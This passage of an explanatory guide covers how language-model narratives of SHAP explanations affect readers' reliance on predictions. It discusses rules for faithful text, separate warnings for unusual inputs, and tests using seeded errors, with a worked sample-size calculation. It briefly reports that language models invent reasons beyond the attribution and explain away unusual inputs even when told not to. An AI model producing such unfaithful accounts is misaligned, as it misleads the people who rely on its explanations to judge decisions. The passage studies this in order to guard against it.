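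Explanations don't seem to make the work feel harder. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) measured people's self-reported workload as they tried to find good settings for a system in a small number of trials. Each person received explanations as a bar chart, a list of rules or a text. None of these formats significantly increased overall workload, and across all three, people reported less mental demand and effort with explanations than without them. Low effort isn't always a good sign, however. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people saw the same feature importances as highlighting, a bar chart or full text, and they often spent very little time on the explanation.

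### Step 3: Limit what the text may say

The text should give the same values and signs as the chart, offer no reasons that the attribution doesn't contain, and name any features it leaves out of the main account. Suppose our house also has a garage that adds 3,000 dollars and old heating that subtracts 3,000, so that the prediction is still 250,000. A narrative could then read:

> The model predicts 250,000 dollars, which is 50,000 above its baseline. Size adds 40,000, location adds 25,000 and age subtracts 15,000. Two smaller contributions, from the garage and the heating, cancel out. These figures don't show what the price would be if a feature changed.

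This narrative is duller than a story about families and riverside walks, but a reader can check every figure in it against the chart. Its last sentence is there because many people draw that conclusion from charts.

Strong evidence shows that language models break these rules on their own, but the evidence that following them improves readers' decisions is weaker. Putting the rules in the prompt is not enough. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues told a language model to use only the information it was given and to invent nothing. Twenty people compared its replies about loans and diabetes risk with replies from templates. Experts rated the language model's replies as less factually correct than the template replies, while laypeople rated them as more correct.

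Asking experts to approve the texts by eye may not work either. Even the three most consistent experts hardly agreed on which replies were correct (a score of 0.018, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For laypeople the score was 0.036. It is safer to have a program compare each value, sign and rank with the attribution table, or to have the language model write sentences with gaps that ordinary software fills with the figures. According to Feustel and colleagues, ConvXAI and TalkToModel, two systems that answer users' questions about a model, use templates to keep their answers faithful.

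Letting readers trace a claim to its source may also help. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people a language model's answers to difficult questions, with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. A SHAP narrative could similarly link each sentence to its bar in the chart, though nobody seems to have tested that.

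People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A narrative that hides inconsistencies between feature contributions may therefore remove a useful clue that the answer is wrong.

### Arguments for and against

A stronger rule would require the text to give reasons against the prediction as well as for it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* is the most direct test of this idea. Its 125 participants, who had finished high school, judged whether a language model's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems were right. The researchers chose problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges because most participants wouldn't be able to solve them. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

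The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the reasoning trace, which the language model wrote before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. For the last two groups, a second language model wrote an explanation after the first had answered. One group's explanation argued for the answer, and the other's argued both for and against it.

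| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 64.0% |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 72.4% |

The figures only partly support the researchers' conclusion that reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, and that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell them apart. One-sided arguments did raise acceptance of both, although acceptance of wrong answers rose by just 3.8 points. With the traces, people accepted wrong answers about as often as with the answer alone, but accepted many more right ones. They were about as accurate as people who read both sides (60.5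 and 60.4 per cent).

The comparison between one-sided and two-sided arguments is the most relevant result for narratives. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high when people read only the arguments in its favour (p = 0.017). People who read both sides also judged more accurately overall than those who saw the answer alone (p = 0.032), but the difference in how well they rejected wrong answers could be due to chance (p = 0.156). People rated the one-sided arguments the most helpful, although these arguments led them to accept the most wrong answers.

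Two-sided arguments may reduce accuracy when readers already know the subject. When participants said they knew the answer immediately, they were right 80.0 per cent of the time when shown only an answer and 61.5 per cent when shown arguments for both sides. Few judgements fell into this category, but a made-up objection could plausibly make someone doubt a correct answer.

These explanations were of a language model's answers, not of an attribution, and the arguments against an answer can be weak. In the printed example, the answer is right, and the argument against it lists mistakes someone might have made, such as forgetting to halve a result. SHAP values don't provide a better argument. Age lowers the predicted price of our house by 15,000 dollars, but this isn't a reason to doubt the 250,000-dollar prediction, because the model has already subtracted it. A good argument against the prediction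 would need other information, for example that similar houses nearby sold for 190,000 dollars.

Other designs use two-sided arguments more selectively. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which giving reasons the AI might be wrong reduced overreliance, and proposes giving them when the user's trust is high. The survey of user experiments describes a system that also explains its second choice, but only when its confidence is low. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) favours Miller's more radical proposal that the AI give evidence for and against each option without recommending one. For a bank, the cheapest of these to try is showing both sides of doubtful cases.

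### Step 4: Show warnings apart from the narrative

An unusual input is one of the best reasons to doubt a prediction, but a narrator may explain it away, as in the electricity study by Lukassen and colleagues. A separate program could compare each input with the model's training data and put a fixed warning above the chart and the text. For a 600-square-metre house, the warning might read: "Only 3 of the 5,000 houses this model learned from were larger than this one."

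This remains a proposal. It rests on a result from language models acting as readers, and no experiment appears to have tested whether people notice such a warning more often when it is separate from the narrative. Warnings could also make people trust cases without them too much. Robbemond and colleagues cite a study by Pennycook and colleagues in which putting warnings on some false news headlines made people believe the headlines without warnings more. Loan officers might likewise treat every case without a warning as safe. A test would need three versions (no warning, a warning inside the text and a warning above it) and should also measure how people respond to ordinary cases.

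### Step 5: Test with wrong predictions and seeded errors

The case for testing before release is the strongest of the five, because ratings have repeatedly failed to reveal harm. Kim and colleagues also advise testing with users before deployment, even for their own most promising ideas.

A bank could prepare 24 past loan applications whose outcomes it knows:

| | Faithful explanation | Explanation with a seeded error |
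|---|---|---|
| Right prediction | 6 cases | 6 cases |
| Wrong prediction | 6 cases | 6 cases |

Staff decide on each application and flag any explanation that looks faulty. The bank then compares the new display with the current one on how often staff follow right predictions, follow wrong predictions, flag faulty explanations and flag sound ones. It should decide before the test how large a rise in overreliance it would accept, because a small rise will be easy to excuse afterwards if satisfaction has risen a lot. Switching to another language model is a reason to repeat the test, because the new one may make different mistakes.

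### How many people the test needs

Suppose that chart readers notice half of the seeded errors, and the bank wants to know if a narrative would lower this to 35 per cent. With one judgement per person, the number of people needed in each group is:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The first z value is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The second is 0.84 for 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it is real.

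$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.25 + 0.2275)}{0.15^2} \approx 166.4$$

Rounded up, that is 167 people per group, or 334 for a chart and a narrative. A common variant of the formula gives 170.

Few experiments on explanation formats have groups this large. *Explaining Too Much?* is an exception, with 559 people in three groups, who solved LSAT-style reasoning problems. Summaries of a language model's reasoning made them trust it more but did not improve their performance. The last column below gives the chance that groups of each size would detect the fall from 50 to 35 per cent with one judgement per person:

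| Experiment | People per group | Chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for and against | 25 | 19% |
| Bogus explanations of Eurovision songs | 40 | 28% |
| Robbemond and colleagues | 57 to 80 | 37% to 49% |
| Marusich and colleagues | 80 | 49% |
| Deng and colleagues | 120 | 66% |
| *Explaining Too Much?* | about 186 | 84% |

These experiments measured other outcomes and collected several judgements per person, so the table doesn't give their actual power. Several judgements help, but less than the same number of extra people would, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. If each person makes m judgements and the correlation between them is ρ, the number of people needed becomes:

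$$n_m = n \times \frac{1 + (m - 1)\rho}{m}$$

With six faulty explanations per person, the bank would need 56 people per group if the correlation is 0.2 and 98 if it is 0.5.

But this saving applies only when people know they are looking for errors. Someone who notices one wrong sign will read the next explanation with more suspicion, so a test of whether staff notice errors unprompted can use only the first error each person sees, and therefore needs the full 167.

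A bank needs an even larger test to show that the narrative is safe, because a small test that finds no difference is weak evidence of safety. If readers of both formats catch half the errors, even a one-sided test with 80 per cent power needs about 310 people per group to show that the narrative lowers detection by less than 10 percentage points, and more than 1,200 per group to show that it lowers detection by less than 5.
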